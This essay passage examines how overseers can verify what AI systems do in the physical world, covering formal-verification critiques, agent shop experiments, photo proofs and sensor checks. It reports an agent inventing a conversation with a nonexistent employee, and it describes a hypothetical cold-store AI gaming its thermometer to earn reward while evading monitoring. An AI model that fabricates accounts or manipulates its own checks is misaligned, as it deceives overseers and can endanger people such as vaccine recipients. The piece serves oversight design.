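Critics doubt that anyone can model the world accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes visible. They also argue that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But that doesn't show that people could read or check such a model, which might exist only inside the AI, as with the predictor in the vault.

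### Is this the machine in the proof?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed against bugs in the code, but not against a short circuit or a failed landing. An analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect code would still leave about 80% of the risk.

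A correct proof helps a buyer only if it describes the actual device they are buying. Dickson asks how anyone would know "that the machine described by the proof is this machine". The wiring might differ from the design, or someone might have added a backdoor. The same problem arises when a military part is separated from its paper certificate. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems would need intensive, continuous physical inspections to back them up.

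*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 paper, proposes using cryptographic authentication to tie the proof to a specified system, and running that system on hardware that nobody has tampered with. This is a reasonable reply for software. Imamura's certificates show how a remote user could match test results to a running program, so Dickson is wrong to claim that there is no way to do it. For hardware, the reply relies on chips and enclosures, which can also fail, as the TEE.fail attack on attestation keys showed.

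The co-author also argues that a world model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model may correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. While the system runs, a monitor can compare observations with predictions and switch to a cautious backup controller if they diverge. This should catch many unintentional modelling errors. It would help less with the vault, because a photograph in front of the lens produces the video the model predicts.

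Dickson and the co-author also disagree about biology. Dickson thinks that proving a virus harmless would require simulating a human body for years. The co-author would ask only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and accepts that such a cautious rule would also block some useful gene therapies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proofs about biology are far beyond current science. The co-author concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, but recommends it for better-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains.

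Omohundro replied in the comments under Dickson's post that engineers don't need to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. But another commenter pointed out that proving a program won't damage anything else requires a description of everything it might affect, not just the description of the program needed to prove that it will resist attack.

Researchers remain divided. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI agents should learn world models suitable for formal analysis, and cites early evidence that this is feasible. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits, partly because even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly.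 Such problems can still be solved in particular cases, as chip designers routinely do. AI systems have also become much better at finding proofs since 2023, as Tegmark and Omohundro predicted. Dickson's main objection still stands, though, because better proofs don't make a sensor's reading or a world model accurate.

### Agents that rely on people and photographs

AI agents already run small businesses and commission physical work that they can't see. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a version of the AI model Claude manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock and prices, and Andon Labs staff filled the shelves at its request. At one point the agent described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. It gave this false account even though nobody had lied to it. An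 overseer reading only the agent's messages couldn't have checked the shelves, as people at the office could.

Later that year, a similar agent ran a vending machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom. Reporters gave it forged documents from a supposed board meeting, and it accepted them and gave away its inventory. Both experiments show that an agent can act on a document without any evidence that the event described in it took place. Neither measured how often such failures happen, and newer models may be harder to fool.

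Photographs have a similar weakness. In December 2025, a DoorDash customer in Austin, Texas, reported that a delivery driver had marked an order as delivered almost immediately and uploaded what appeared to be an AI-generated picture of the bag at the front door. DoorDash investigated and permanently removed the driver's account. A camera that signs its photographs would have made the generated picture harder to pass off as real. But if a driver photographs a real bag at the right door and then takes it away, the signature, time and location can all be correct.

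A customer will notice if a food delivery doesn't arrive, but an AI agent that hires someone to clean a distant gutter may have nobody at the site to notice if the work isn't done. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks, and some jobs ask for a photograph as proof. One early job paid for a picture of a person holding a sign saying that an AI had paid them to hold it. Because the job was to produce the photograph, the photograph was good evidence that the person had done it. A picture of a clean gutter is weaker evidence, because it could show a different gutter or the same gutter last year.

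Random visits would help if the worker didn't know in advance which jobs the overseer would check. If an independent inspector visits 5% of the sites, a worker who fakes every job has about an even chance of being caught within 14 jobs. The visits would help much less if the agent hired the inspector through the same website and accepted another photograph as proof.

### Who can influence the evidence

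The officials in Xi'an had to enter the monitoring station to block its samplers, but the AI system in the cold store can already affect the thermometer through the fans it controls. If its developers reward it for a 4 °C reading and low electricity use, it may learn to blow cold air at the thermometer, which takes less power than cooling the room. Every signed reading would still be true of the air around the thermometer, even if the rest of the room were too warm.

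Extra thermometers have the same limit as three loggers packed by one supplier. Suppose the system can falsify each of k sensors independently with probability q, but with probability s it can influence all of them at once. The chance that every sensor is wrong is

P = s + (1 − s)qᵏ

With q = 0.1 and s = 0.02, this is about 12% for one sensor, 2.1% for three and 2.0% for ten. After the third sensor, the overseer should look for the common influence instead of adding thermometers. It might be a shared network, or a contractor whom the AI system hires to service all ten. Treating s as fixed may also be too optimistic, because a system that searches for high readings on every sensor is in effect searching for that common influence.

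The overseer therefore needs at least one check that the AI system can't arrange. In the cold store, this could be a logger that sits among the vials and that the system can't read or service, or an inspector it doesn't hire or schedule. For the diamond, someone could give the stone itself a test that glass would fail. Developers should also be careful about training the system on the results of these checks, since that would reward it for influencing the checks as well.

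When to check depends on whether the damage can be reversed. If a monthly inspection finds glass in the vault, the owner may still recover the diamond or claim on the insurance. Giving a patient spoiled vaccine is harder to put right, so someone should read the independent logger before the vials leave the store.
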